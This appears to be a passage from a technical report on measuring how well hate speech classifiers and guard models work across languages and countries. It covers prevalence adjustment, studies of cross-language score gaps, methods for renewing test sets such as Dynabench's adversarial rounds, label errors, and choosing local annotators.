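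Changing the common prevalence affects the size of the gaps in precision but not the order of the locales. At a given prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, so the locale with the highest ratio always ranks first.

Adjusting average precision to a common prevalence takes slightly more work. For each truly hateful item in the ranking, the tester finds the recall (the share of all hateful items that rank at least as high) and the false-positive rate (the share of all harmless items that rank higher). The tester puts these into the precision formula with the common prevalence, then averages the results. In the first section's example, the hateful posts ranked first and fourth out of five, and the average precision was 0.75. At a common prevalence of 10%, precision at the first hateful post is still 1. At the second, recall is 1 and the false-positive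 rate is two-thirds, so precision is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3), or about 0.14. The adjusted average precision is 0.57. Unlike simple precision, average precision can put two locales in a different order at a different common prevalence, because one classifier may be better at the top of the ranking and another further down.

For Nigeria, the bell-curve assumption gives an average precision of about 43% at a prevalence of 0.7%. Anyone with the scores and labels could calculate the adjusted figure without that assumption.

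The adjustment changes only the proportion of hateful posts, so it does not remove any extra false positives caused by local habits such as swearing. Whether those reflect a flaw in the classifier depends partly on whether a person who knows the local language could have made fewer of them.

### A comparison with native speakers

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) compared scores across languages in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, which adds sentences in ten more languages, written or validated by native-speaking experts. The systems were a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier, and three guard models (PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard). The researchers chose two kinds of sentence that a word list would tend to get wrong: hateful sentences with no slur, swear word or open insult,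 and harmless sentences that resembled hate, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to object to it.

Sabadin and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each system ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and prevalence does not affect it. The researchers calculated balanced accuracy for the native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. This is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a person labelled correctly. Random guessing also gives 0.5 on this measure.

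| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The Arabic and Hindi sentences were not especially hard for people, so the low scores in those languages are mostly due to the guard models. In French, however, the annotators themselves judged 55% of the officially harmless sentences to be hateful, so a classifier that disagrees with the official labels may be right.

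The larger guard models improved on the small one in almost every language, but gained little or nothing in the two where it was weakest, Arabic and Hindi. In the other nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the larger models. It rose by only about 0.04 in Arabic and not at all in Hindi, although PolyGuard's training included both languages. The toxicity classifier did better on the Hindi sentences than any guard model, which suggests that their Latin script is not an insurmountable obstacle.

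The large Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the hateful Hindi sentences and only 9% of the English ones. A benchmark that reported only false positives would have hidden this gap, because the model flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi sentences, its lowest rate in any language, and 26% of the harmless English ones. It seems to flag fewer harmless sentences in Hindi because it recognises less of the text.

Some gap between the best and worst languages will appear by chance, so Sabadin and colleagues estimated its size by repeatedly shuffling the results between languages. The large Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate differed by 11.2 points between its best and worst languages, about what chance alone would produce. The share of hate it missed differed by 68.6 points, compared with about 23.5 expected by chance.

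All three researchers have ties to a company that develops moderation software, and they argue for the kind of approach it works on. However, they did not test its products, and they published each system's output on every sentence. A better reason for caution is that Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are designed to check requests to language models, but were used here to judge hate speech. The sentences are also artificial and deliberately difficult, so an AUC of 0.54 does not mean that a guard model is useless on ordinary Hindi posts.

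### Why one threshold behaves differently in different places

Even a classifier that ranks posts equally well in every locale may need different thresholds, partly because prevalence varies. Suppose a hate speech classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for a balanced set, like the toxicity scores in the first section's forum example. In a locale with prevalence π, a post has a better than even chance of being hateful only if it scores above 1 − π. The cut-off would be 0.983 at India's prevalence and 0.998 at Kenya's.

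A platform might want the same precision in both countries. To reach 41% precision in Kenya without losing recall, the classifier in the earlier example would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.23%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually lowers recall too. If the classifier is equally good in both countries, the platform therefore has to choose between equally reliable flags and equal protection from hate.

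The scores themselves can also be higher in one language than in another. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, found this in German. Among about 2.7 million European tweets, the median toxicity score from Perspective was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere. To check whether the German tweets were actually more toxic, the researchers translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations.

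Nogara and colleagues got similar results when they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, which makes it less likely that the English scores were lower only because machine translation softens insults. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English, although encyclopedias contain few insults. More than 10% of all German scores took one of a handful of values, identical to eight decimal places, which suggests a fault in the model. The researchers could not find the cause because they had no access to the model.

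Even when median scores differ only slightly, the number of tweets above a threshold can differ greatly. A site that removed every tweet scoring above 0.7 would remove about ten times as many of the vaccine tweets in German as in English translation. The difference was largest for the tweets with the highest German scores, the ones a 0.7 threshold affects. Without human labels, the experiment cannot show how many of the removals would be mistakes, but it does show that a site with one threshold would apply a much stricter standard to German speakers.

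Scores for a single sentence can vary even more. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reports that a harmless sentence in which the writer mentions being a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 clearly toxic English sentences into five languages. Average scores were higher in German and Portuguese than in English, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese. An earlier study found that Portuguese comments score lower once translated into English. The translator may have softened those comments, but softening cannot easily explain why sentences translated into Portuguese scored higher than the English originals.

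Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, used Perspective to measure toxicity in about 20 million Hindi posts from an Indian video and image platform, with a threshold of 0.2 rather than the 0.5 to 0.7 that researchers generally use. Kalra chose this threshold after comparing Perspective's scores at several thresholds with Hindi-reading students' labels for a random set of posts. A threshold of 0.1 caught more of the toxic posts, but F1 was higher at 0.2. At 0.7, Perspective would have caught fewer of these Hindi posts while flagging far too many German ones. The 0.2 threshold may not suit other Hindi text, because Kalra's posts were largely text extracted from images and the students were at an American university.

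Setting a separate threshold for each language or country cannot fix a classifier that ranks posts badly. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese, and missed 54% of hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could make the error rates in the two languages more alike. But the classifier's AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so it would still make many errors of one kind or the other in both languages. A benchmark that reports results both at a fixed threshold and across all thresholds lets users see whether a new threshold would help.

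### Local words inside English sentences

Scores also differ within English. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave 0.97 to a short English sentence containing a common obscenity, but 0.10 when a Hindi word with the same meaning replaced it. The Hindi word was in Latin letters, as Indians often write it in English posts. A sentence containing "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists, scored 0.18, but 0.71 when the insult was spelled out in ordinary English. Perspective also scored a harmless sentence too high, giving 0.74 to "You are a Tamilian!" and 0.17 to "You are a Californian!"

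To look for such words systematically, Ghosh and colleagues collected 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 in India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they listed words that were unusually common in tweets that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with that country's other tweets and with toxic tweets elsewhere. They then substituted each noun for "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "You are a person", and used the changes in score to group the words. Some words, such as "muslim" and "feminist", raised scores even in harmless sentences, while some local slurs hardly raised them.

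The method needs no labelled tweets, but someone still has to judge which words are offensive. Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters in each country, whose judgements mostly matched what the researchers expected. In India, raters found words like "muslim" no more offensive than words that had left the scores unchanged, so Perspective's scores should not have changed for them. In Nigeria, raters found the corresponding group of words somewhat offensive, and slightly more so than the group in which the researchers had expected to find under-detected slurs. If the researchers had relied on their own judgement, they would have counted some of Perspective's correct score changes as errors.

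These examples show what kinds of mistakes Perspective made, but not how often it made them. The scores are also from 2021 or earlier, before Jigsaw described the newer byte-based model. Jigsaw now lists "Hinglish", a mixture of Hindi and English, among Perspective's supported languages, but not Turkish, one of the eight languages in *HateDay*.

### A small gap on translated items

Some newer guard models have much smaller reported gaps. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model for English and ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. When the model checked users' requests to a language model, its F1 was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the other ten languages. The gap was also about 0.01 when it checked the language model's answers. Compared with the differences in *HateDay*, these gaps make the problem look almost solved.

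However, Bramhecha and colleagues translated the test items with Google Translate rather than collecting them from ten Indian language communities. They started from existing English items about general harms and attempts to trick a language model, and from Hindi items about religion, caste and other local matters. The result shows that the model treats translated versions of an item consistently, which is useful. It gives little evidence of how the model handles a Tamil insult that has no English or Hindi equivalent, or Hindi in Latin letters, since Google Translate normally writes Hindi in its own script. The researchers also produced the training items with the same translation process, so the model had already learned from text in the translator's style.

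In the set that starts from Hindi, F1 on users' requests about religion, caste and similar matters was 0.847 in English and averaged 0.851 in the other languages, so the gap disappeared. But scores in nearly every language were lower than on the general items. A small gap between languages can therefore mean that a model handles local matters somewhat less well in all of them.

Bramhecha and colleagues also tested six languages they had left out of training. They describe the loss as marginal, at about 4–8%. For users' requests, F1 was 0.84 in Nepali but 0.75 in Konkani, about 13 points below the average for the trained languages.

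They also report that the model flagged none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for contrast, unsafe ones. The reported percentages give little reason to trust this result. The model was right on 100% of the safe prompts, 58.57% of the unsafe ones and 58.67% overall, which is consistent with a test of 450 prompts in which only one counted as safe. A false-positive rate of zero on one prompt is no reason to expect few false alarms in any language.

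*IndicGuard* and the study by Sabadin and colleagues cover different models and tasks, so their results can both be correct. But PolyGuard's developers also trained it on many languages, with heavy use of machine translation, and it scored close to chance on the romanised Hindi sentences that native speakers had written or checked. A one-point gap on translated items is therefore weak evidence that the gap would be as small on what people in those places write.

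## How can a test set be kept up to date?

A test set built from what people in one place write starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. Organisers can renew it by drawing a new random sample of posts, by generating items automatically from sources that carry dates, by adding new items to a pool while keeping all the old ones, or by asking people to write items that a current classifier misclassifies. Scores from these four designs measure different things, so a classifier can improve greatly on one and hardly at all on another.

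### A fresh random sample

The simplest design is to draw a new random sample in the same way each round. The organisers define a population, such as all public English posts from Kenya in one quarter, and pick posts from it at random. People label the posts without seeing any classifier's score, and the organisers then run every classifier on them. The result estimates how well each classifier would have done on that traffic, with the content it is meant to detect at its real prevalence. *HateDay* is a sample of this kind from a single day. Spreading the sample over a quarter would need no more labels and would make the result less dependent on one day's news.

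The sample has to be drawn at random because searching for keywords distorts the result. Makers of hate speech datasets often search this way, as Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning from the Worst*. A test set collected with a list of slurs contains little hate that avoids those slurs, so a classifier that relies on the same words will seem to catch nearly all hate speech.

Drawing a random sample also requires access to the traffic. Di Bonaventura and colleagues say the difficulty of continuously collecting social media posts is an obstacle to repeating their test on dated Reddit posts.

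### Automatic renewal from dated sources

For some tasks, a public source already holds the correct answers and their dates, so nobody has to label anything. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Masked Language Models on Temporal Concept Drift* (Margatina, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to test whether language models' knowledge was out of date. The researchers chose 16 kinds of fact, such as which team an athlete plays for, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank sentence for each. Their program collects the facts that were true in a given period and inserts them into the sentences. It can produce a new test for every month, but the researchers used quarterly tests covering 2019 to 2022.

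The program also compares each period with the one before and sorts the facts into unchanged, updated, new and deleted. Without this step, the test would show little about ageing, because few facts change. In the main version of the test, about 95% of the facts in a quarter were unchanged and 1.8% were updated, so a model that missed every update would lose less than two points overall. (One passage of the paper swaps the two percentages, but its discussion of the results describes nearly all the facts as unchanged.)

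Margatina and colleagues tested 11 versions of RoBERTa, each trained on tweets up to a different quarter. The versions did about equally well on unchanged facts. Each version tended to do best on updated facts from the last quarter of its training data, and worse on those from the next quarter. The score on updated facts estimates how much of the latest change a model has learned, which an overall score would hide.

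No database keeps track of which posts are hateful, so the nearest equivalent may be a dictionary. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that others could repeat their test of new words with sources such as Wiktionary and Urban Dictionary, which keep adding entries. Organisers could then report results separately for sentences with established words, new words, and old words with new senses. People would still have to judge whether each sentence was hateful.

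*MMBench-Live* automates the answers as well. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, describe a program that renews MMBench, a multiple-choice test of how well AI models understand images. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each task in the original test, along with features that recur in its images. Many of the questions about spatial relations, for example, use maps.
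2. The program searches for recent images, and another model checks the first ten results. If fewer than seven suit the task, the program rewrites the search, up to a fixed limit.
3. Other models write a question about each image, an answer, and a list of steps for working the answer out.
4. Separate tools carry out the steps, for example by detecting objects or reading text in the image. A language model that cannot see the image then answers from the tools' output alone. The program keeps the question only if the two answers agree.

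An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. The first update contained about 5,900 questions, and in samples checked by hand, 96% of the answers were correct. Six models' overall scores on the old and new tests had a rank correlation of 0.83, which is encouraging, though six models is a very small sample.

The researchers then built a second version, using Qwen models instead of OpenAI's to describe the tasks and choose the images. Five of the six tested models scored between 2.2 and 3.1 points lower on this version than on the first. The sixth, Qwen3-VL, which is from the same family as the models that chose the images, scored 2.0 points higher and moved from third place to first. One comparison cannot prove that a test favours models related to those used to build it, but organisers who automate a test should check whether the results change when they build it with another company's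 models.

A score on *MMBench-Live* estimates performance on recent images of the kinds in the original test, but only where the program can find suitable images and confirm the answers. Requiring confirmation probably removes some of the hardest questions, because the tools may fail on them. The problem would be worse for hate speech, because if a language model supplied the labels, the score would measure agreement with that model. The guard models in the previous section missed most of the romanised Hindi hate, so their labels would be a poor way to check whether another classifier had caught it.

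A model is less likely to have seen fresh items in training than those in a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing one model's confidence on the original questions with its confidence on reworded ones. The model was 1.2 percentage points more confident on the original wording for MMBench, and 0.6 points more confident for *MMBench-Live*. The model is unlikely to have memorised newly generated questions, so at least part of the difference in confidence probably has another cause.

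### A pool that only grows

Organisers who collect new items also have to decide what to do with the old ones. One option is to keep them all. *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) does this by merging many existing image collections into two "Lifelong Benchmarks" of 1.69 million and 1.98 million images, and anyone could keep adding to them. The researchers' main aim is to use a large and varied pool to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the quirks of one test set.

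A score on such a pool estimates accuracy on everything its makers have collected so far. This differs from accuracy on current traffic, and the gap widens as the pool ages. Suppose a pool has ten rounds of equal size, and a classifier is right on 90% of the items in the first nine rounds but only 70% of those in the newest. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 88%, a fall of only two points, although its error rate on new items has tripled. Organisers can avoid this problem by dating every item and reporting each round separately.

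Testing models on the whole pool also takes more and more computing time. Prabhu and colleagues reduced this time with a method called Sort & Search, which resembles exams that choose questions to suit the candidate. They ranked the images by how many earlier models had classified them correctly. They then ran each new model on a small selection, spread evenly from the easiest image to the hardest, and found the cut-off that best separated its successes from its failures. They assumed the model would be right on every image easier than the cut-off and wrong on every harder one. This cut the computing time from 180 days on one graphics processor to five hours.

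With a selection of 100 images, the method's predictions of whether a model would succeed on an individual image were wrong 15–17% of the time. Selecting more than about 1,000 images didn't help further, because almost all the remaining error came from the assumption that images have the same order of difficulty for every model.

That assumption would be risky in a benchmark covering many languages. The toxicity classifier in the previous section did worse than every guard model in English but better than all of them on romanised Hindi, so a single order of difficulty could not suit both kinds of classifier. Sort & Search also saves only computing time, and for a test set of 20,000 short posts, labelling costs far more than computing. Old items are still worth keeping because they already have labels and anyone can run a new classifier on them.

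### How Dynabench worked

Most posts in a random sample are harmless and easy to classify. In an adversarial round, people write items that they expect the classifier to get wrong. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known system for this, a website developed by Facebook's AI researchers and several universities and later transferred to MLCommons, a non-profit.

A person using Dynabench typed in a text and chose its correct label. The model classified the text at once, and the site showed its probabilities, so the writer could see how close they had come to fooling the model and try another wording. If the model was wrong, other people checked the writer's label. At the end of a round, the organisers trained a new model on the collected items and older data, put it on the site, and invited people to try to fool it. The main measure was the validated model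 error rate, which is the number of errors other people confirmed divided by the number of items written.

Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds on hate speech, using the RoBERTa model each time. They hired and trained 20 annotators, who had to know where to find online hate and how to recognise it.

| Round | Data used to train the model under attack | Items written | Share that fooled the model |
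|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 older public datasets | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | The same, plus round 1 | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | The same, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 10,152 | 27.7% |

The last column estimates how often these annotators, following their instructions, could fool that particular model. These figures don't cleanly measure the model's progress, because the task also changed. In the first round, annotators wrote whatever they thought might work. In the second, Vidgen and colleagues gave them a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and in the last two, annotators took ideas from real hateful websites. From the second round on, half of the items were made by slightly editing another item to reverse its correct label, for instance by replacing a minority group with "the local council". Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's response.

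How hard an item was for a classifier also depended on which model the item was written to fool. On test items from round 1, the first model had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and for harmless items) of 44.8 out of 100, where random guessing would have scored about 49. It scored 60.9 on items from round 4, which annotators wrote against a much stronger model. The fourth model scored highest on round 1, at 92.0, and scored 76.0 on round 4. Because round 1 was harder than round 4 for the first model but easier for the fourth, the rounds have no simple order of difficulty. A later section considers how to compare them. A classifier that was not on the site during a round also has an advantage over the one that was, since annotators were not looking for its mistakes. Kiela and colleagues recommend putting several different models on the site at once to reduce this problem.

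The website could also support the other designs, because it had most of the features that regular re-testing needs. The person in charge of a task could start a new round at any time, and uploading a new dataset automatically tested every model that users had submitted (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022, *Dynatask*). By 2022 the site had hosted 38 rounds of data collection across 24 tasks, so few tasks can have had many rounds.

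### Did more rounds produce better classifiers?

Accuracy on HateCheck's short test sentences rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck is not an independent check, because it tests many of the same weaknesses that they had asked annotators to exploit in round 2.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues later ran four Dynabench models, labelled r1 to r4, on the Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The mean macro F1 was 0.598 for r1, 0.553 for r2, 0.564 for r3 and 0.592 for r4, so more rounds did not improve on r1. The ranking is the same without 2017, which has very few posts.

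Di Bonaventura and colleagues describe the four models as trained on successive rounds. These appear to be the models in the table. If so, the comparison is between r1, which was trained on no adversarial items, and models trained on more and more of them, up to three rounds for r4.

From 2018 to 2022, r1 caught between 23% and 29% of each year's hateful posts and flagged between 4% and 7% of the harmless ones. r4 caught 27–30% of the hateful posts and flagged 7–14% of the harmless ones. These figures come from the printed scores, using the same calculation as GPT-4o's recall and false-positive rate earlier. The extra rounds of training made the model flag more posts, but many of the additional flags were on harmless ones.

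The training mix may be part of the cause. Kiela and colleagues cite an experiment on question answering in which training only on adversarial items made a model worse on ordinary ones, while training on both kinds did not. They caution that this may not hold if one kind greatly outnumbers the other. Vidgen and colleagues included the older datasets, but they repeated the second round's training items a hundred times when they trained the third model. Those copies would have made up about 60% of its training data. A model trained on a different mix might have done better on Reddit.

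The share of items that fooled the model fell by half between the first round and the fourth, but the Reddit results show no large drop in mistakes on ordinary posts. Whatever the cause, someone following only the first figure would have overestimated how much the model had improved on those posts.

### A theory of adversarial rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether adversarial rounds can go on producing better models indefinitely. They generously assumed that developers can train a classifier that is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of whatever data they receive, and that annotators then return a fair sample of everything it gets wrong. The organisers mix these failures, in equal parts, with the original data and the failures from earlier rounds, and the developers train the next classifier on the mixture. At the end, the classifiers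 vote on each item.

Three classifiers trained this way can do far better than one. The vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong about the same item. Suppose that the original data match the population of interest, so the first classifier is wrong on at most ε of all items. These failures make up half of the data for the second classifier. Since it is wrong on at most ε of the whole mixture, it can be wrong on at most 2ε of that half. The share of all items that both get wrong is therefore at most

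ε × 2ε = 2ε².

The third classifier's data have three equal parts, so it can be wrong on at most 3ε of each. It and the first classifier are therefore both wrong on at most 3ε² of all items. The second classifier may be wrong on up to 2ε of all items, so it and the third are both wrong on at most 6ε². Adding the three overlaps gives an upper limit of 11ε² on the vote's error. If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of items. The constant 11 comes from this simplified case, but Shirali and colleagues prove in general that the error is of order ε², plus a term that grows with the difference between the original data and the population.

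For the same arithmetical reason, more rounds do not improve the guarantee. After ten rounds of failures, the mixture has eleven parts, and a classifier that is wrong on 5% of the whole could be wrong on 55% of any one part. It can therefore start failing again on examples from earlier rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds from three up, and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases in which the final error is at least ε²/8.

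This describes the worst case, so a particular project could still make progress. To see how often progress stalls, the researchers simulated the process on a set of small photographs and a set of sentence pairs. They kept only items that an earlier model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The vote's error still levelled off above zero, and runs that did badly early on usually continued to do badly.

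A two-level design can guarantee a lower error rate. The organisers run three rounds and combine the classifiers by vote, then include that vote's failures in the starting data for another three rounds. After a third set of three rounds, the three combined classifiers vote. The first combined classifier is wrong on a share of order ε² of cases. The second is wrong on a share of order ε of those failures, so both are wrong together on a share of order ε³. The researchers prove that this design cannot guarantee ε⁴, the square of the first classifier's error. The improvement requires nine rounds, each of which depends on the one before. For comparison, the four hate speech rounds took Vidgen and colleagues' annotators four months.

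The theory is about training better models. Re-testing a finished classifier does not retrain it, so neither the guarantees nor the forgetting applies directly. The result about wrong labels matters for both training and re-testing.

### Wrong labels among the failures

If an item has the wrong label, a classifier that gives the right answer seems to have failed. A search for failures will therefore collect wrong labels along with real mistakes, and wrong labels will make up a larger share of the collection as classifiers improve. If 2% of labels are wrong, for example, a classifier that makes no mistakes will still seem to fail on 2% of items.

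| Real error rate | Apparent failures per 1,000 items | Share of these due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 real + 20 from wrong labels | 29% |
| 1% | 10 real + 20 from wrong labels | 67% |

Wrong labels also inflate the error rate on a random sample, where a real rate of 1% would look like 3%. Adversarial rounds make the problem worse because the apparent failures are fed into the next round. Shirali and colleagues model wrong labels by giving a share of the items random labels. If that share is larger than ε, these items soon make up a substantial part of the training data, and the classifiers may do badly on everything else.

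Dynabench had other people confirm each error, because checking removes some of the wrong labels. If the checkers caught four out of five wrong labels, the share of wrong labels in the table's second row would fall from 67% to 29%. In the first hate speech round, experts reviewed 1,011 disputed items and removed 385.

Annotators sometimes disagree because they have different ideas of what is hateful, and a second reader cannot correct this. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Excluding the small edits, alpha was 0.82 in the second round, 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. A fall like this would be expected if the search for failures drifts towards cases on which people disagree. The change in instructions may also have caused it, since annotators wrote more subtle and implicit hate in the last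 two rounds.

### Using random and adversarial items together

Adversarial items reveal weaknesses, but they do not estimate everyday error rates. The annotators chose what to write, and nobody knows how often people post similar things. The model's error rate on a forum could therefore be much lower than the 27.7% in the fourth round or, if the forum is full of unfamiliar slang, higher.

Kiela and colleagues defend the adversarial approach by arguing that worst-case performance matters more than average performance when a system deals with people in critical settings. Random samples are bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a classifier misses a kind of threat that appears in one post in 100,000. A random sample of 20,000 posts has about an 18% chance of containing at least one example, yet a platform with ten million posts a day would let through about a hundred of these threats. An annotator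 who suspected the weakness could confirm it in minutes.

A round can include both random posts and adversarial items, as long as the organisers report the results separately. A combined error rate would depend mainly on how many adversarial items they include. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 2% of random posts and 40% of adversarial items would have a combined error rate of 3.8% on 20,000 random posts and 1,000 adversarial items. With 5,000 adversarial items, the same classifier's combined rate would be 9.6%.

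For the random part, the organisers can report precision, recall, average precision and prevalence. For the adversarial part, they can list each kind of attack with the number of attempts and successes, and name the classifiers that the writers were trying to fool. Results from either part can also guide work on the other. For example, if annotators discover that a classifier misses insults written in emoji, the organisers can search recent traffic for similar posts to estimate how common they are.

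Old adversarial items remain useful for checking whether a weakness has returned. Kiela and colleagues compare them to software tests, which programmers keep when they write new ones. They suggest evaluating models on every past round and on good fixed test sets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds.

Success rates also depend on who writes the items. When Vidgen and colleagues first evaluated their second round, the same annotators had written the training and test items, and the model did well. Its performance dropped substantially on items from annotators whose writing was not in its training data.

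## Who should write and label a local test set?

The choice of writers matters even more when a test set is meant to represent a particular place. Outsiders may not know the local insults, and people from different parts of one country may judge the same word differently. Organisers therefore need to decide whose language they are testing before they recruit anyone.

### Defining the locale

Language alone is often too broad a criterion for choosing who writes and labels a test set. Swahili speakers live in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and several other countries, and an insult in one may mean little in another. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) covers 1,580 English posts, each with five labels, one each for Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. A country can also be too broad. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues,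 2025) gives the example of "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

Dialect and script matter too. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends HateCheck to ten languages, using one variety of each, including Egyptian Arabic, Argentinian Spanish and Hindi in Latin letters. A good score on its Arabic sentences is weak evidence of how a classifier handles Moroccan Arabic. Sometimes the writers and labellers should come from a particular community rather than a region, for example when its members use a slur among themselves that outsiders would take for abuse.

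Finding posts from the chosen place is harder than defining the place. In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022), only 0.6% of users had tagged a country in their messages. The researchers assigned the others a country using the location in their profiles or, failing that, where their followers lived. Profile locations are unreliable. *The Geography of Information Diffusion in Online Discourse on Europe and Migration* (2024) could assign a country to only 38% of users, and people had entered their nationality, their country of origin or their current home. *Designing weighted and multiplex networks for deep learning user geolocation in Twitter* (2021) compared profiles with the coordinates attached to tweets. Among users who named one recognisable city, a quarter were more than 161 km from it, though many of them were probably still in the right country.

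Even rare errors can distort the sample for a country with a small share of users. Suppose one in a hundred English-speaking users lives in Kenya. A method that finds all of them but also places one in a thousand other users in Kenya produces a "Kenyan" sample in which about 9% of users live elsewhere. If 0.2% of Kenyan posts and 0.7% of other posts are hateful, as in *HateDay*, the misplaced users would write about a quarter of the hateful posts in the sample.

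A tweet's location also does not determine its language. Muhammad and colleagues searched for African-language tweets by place and keyword, but people in one place use several languages, and the same keyword can occur in more than one language. They trained their own program to identify the language of a tweet and asked annotators to mark any tweets it had misidentified.

### What translation loses

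Once the locale is defined, organisers can translate an existing test set, write new items locally, or label what people there have already posted. Most choose translation. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 recent multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Of the individual language versions of these datasets, 56% were translations from English, 36% came from people writing in the language itself, and 8% were partial adaptations.

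Uppadhyay and colleagues report in their abstract that 36% of languages appear in only one benchmark, but the count in their paper, 48 of 219, comes to 22%. Nobody can check a result in those languages against a second test. Only about 25 of the language versions concerned safety or toxicity, nearly all in languages that already have plenty of data. The researchers also found that the datasets covering the most languages relied most on translation and reflected local culture least.

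Translators notice some losses as they work. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) adapted HateCheck for Singapore by having bilingual translators correct drafts from ChatGPT and Google Translate. One template told someone to go away forever, using an English obscenity with no direct Malay equivalent. The translators replaced it with a natural Malay phrase that means "die forever", but a classifier might now flag the sentence as a death wish, so the two versions no longer test quite the same thing. Of 671 Malay templates, the translators kept 454 machine translations, wrote 209 versions themselves and dropped eight. For Tamil, they kept 254, wrote 227 and dropped 12.

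The original English HateCheck tests whether a classifier can recognise slurs that a group has reclaimed and harmless words that look like slurs. Röttger and colleagues left both kinds of test out of *Multilingual HateCheck* because most of its ten languages had no direct equivalents.

Other losses can't be seen by reading the translated set. A translator who starts from English sentences may write "aboki" for "friend", but has no reason to write an item in which a southern Nigerian uses it as an insult. The set therefore doesn't test the classifier on the insult, and the score looks better than it should.

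### Writing tests from templates

HateCheck and the test sets based on it are the main examples of tests that experts write to a plan. Each "functional test" covers one kind of statement, such as a direct threat, hate phrased as a question, or a harmless remark that quotes hate in order to condemn it. The English version has 29 of these, chosen after a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people who worked on online hate for non-profit organisations in Britain, the United States and Germany. Most sentences come from templates with a gap for a group's name, so every group gets the same number of sentences. This makes it easy to see when a classifier catches threats against women but misses the same threats against Muslims.

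For the multilingual version, Röttger and colleagues asked native-speaking experts to adapt the English sentences freely instead of translating them word for word. The experts also changed some of the groups the tests cover, so only the Hindi tests include people of lower caste. But the definition of hate stayed the same in every language, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that its list of protected groups broadly reflects Western law.

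*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) changed the list of protected categories for Southeast Asia. Local experts consulted each country's legislation before suggesting which groups to include. People living with HIV are a category in the Philippines and Vietnam but not in Indonesia or Thailand, and vulnerable workers are a category only in Thailand. A classifier that ignores an attack on people with HIV would therefore lose points on the Philippine test but not on the Thai one. Twelve general language models had an average F1 of 78 out of 100 in Vietnamese and 67 in Tagalog. Nearly all of them did badly on sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

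Local experts can't fully make up for the limits of templates. The tests still start from an English list, so a kind of hate that exists only in Thailand goes untested unless someone adds a test for it. Ng and colleagues also left out sentences that mix languages, such as Tagalog with English, although they describe mixing as common online and a frequent way to evade moderation.

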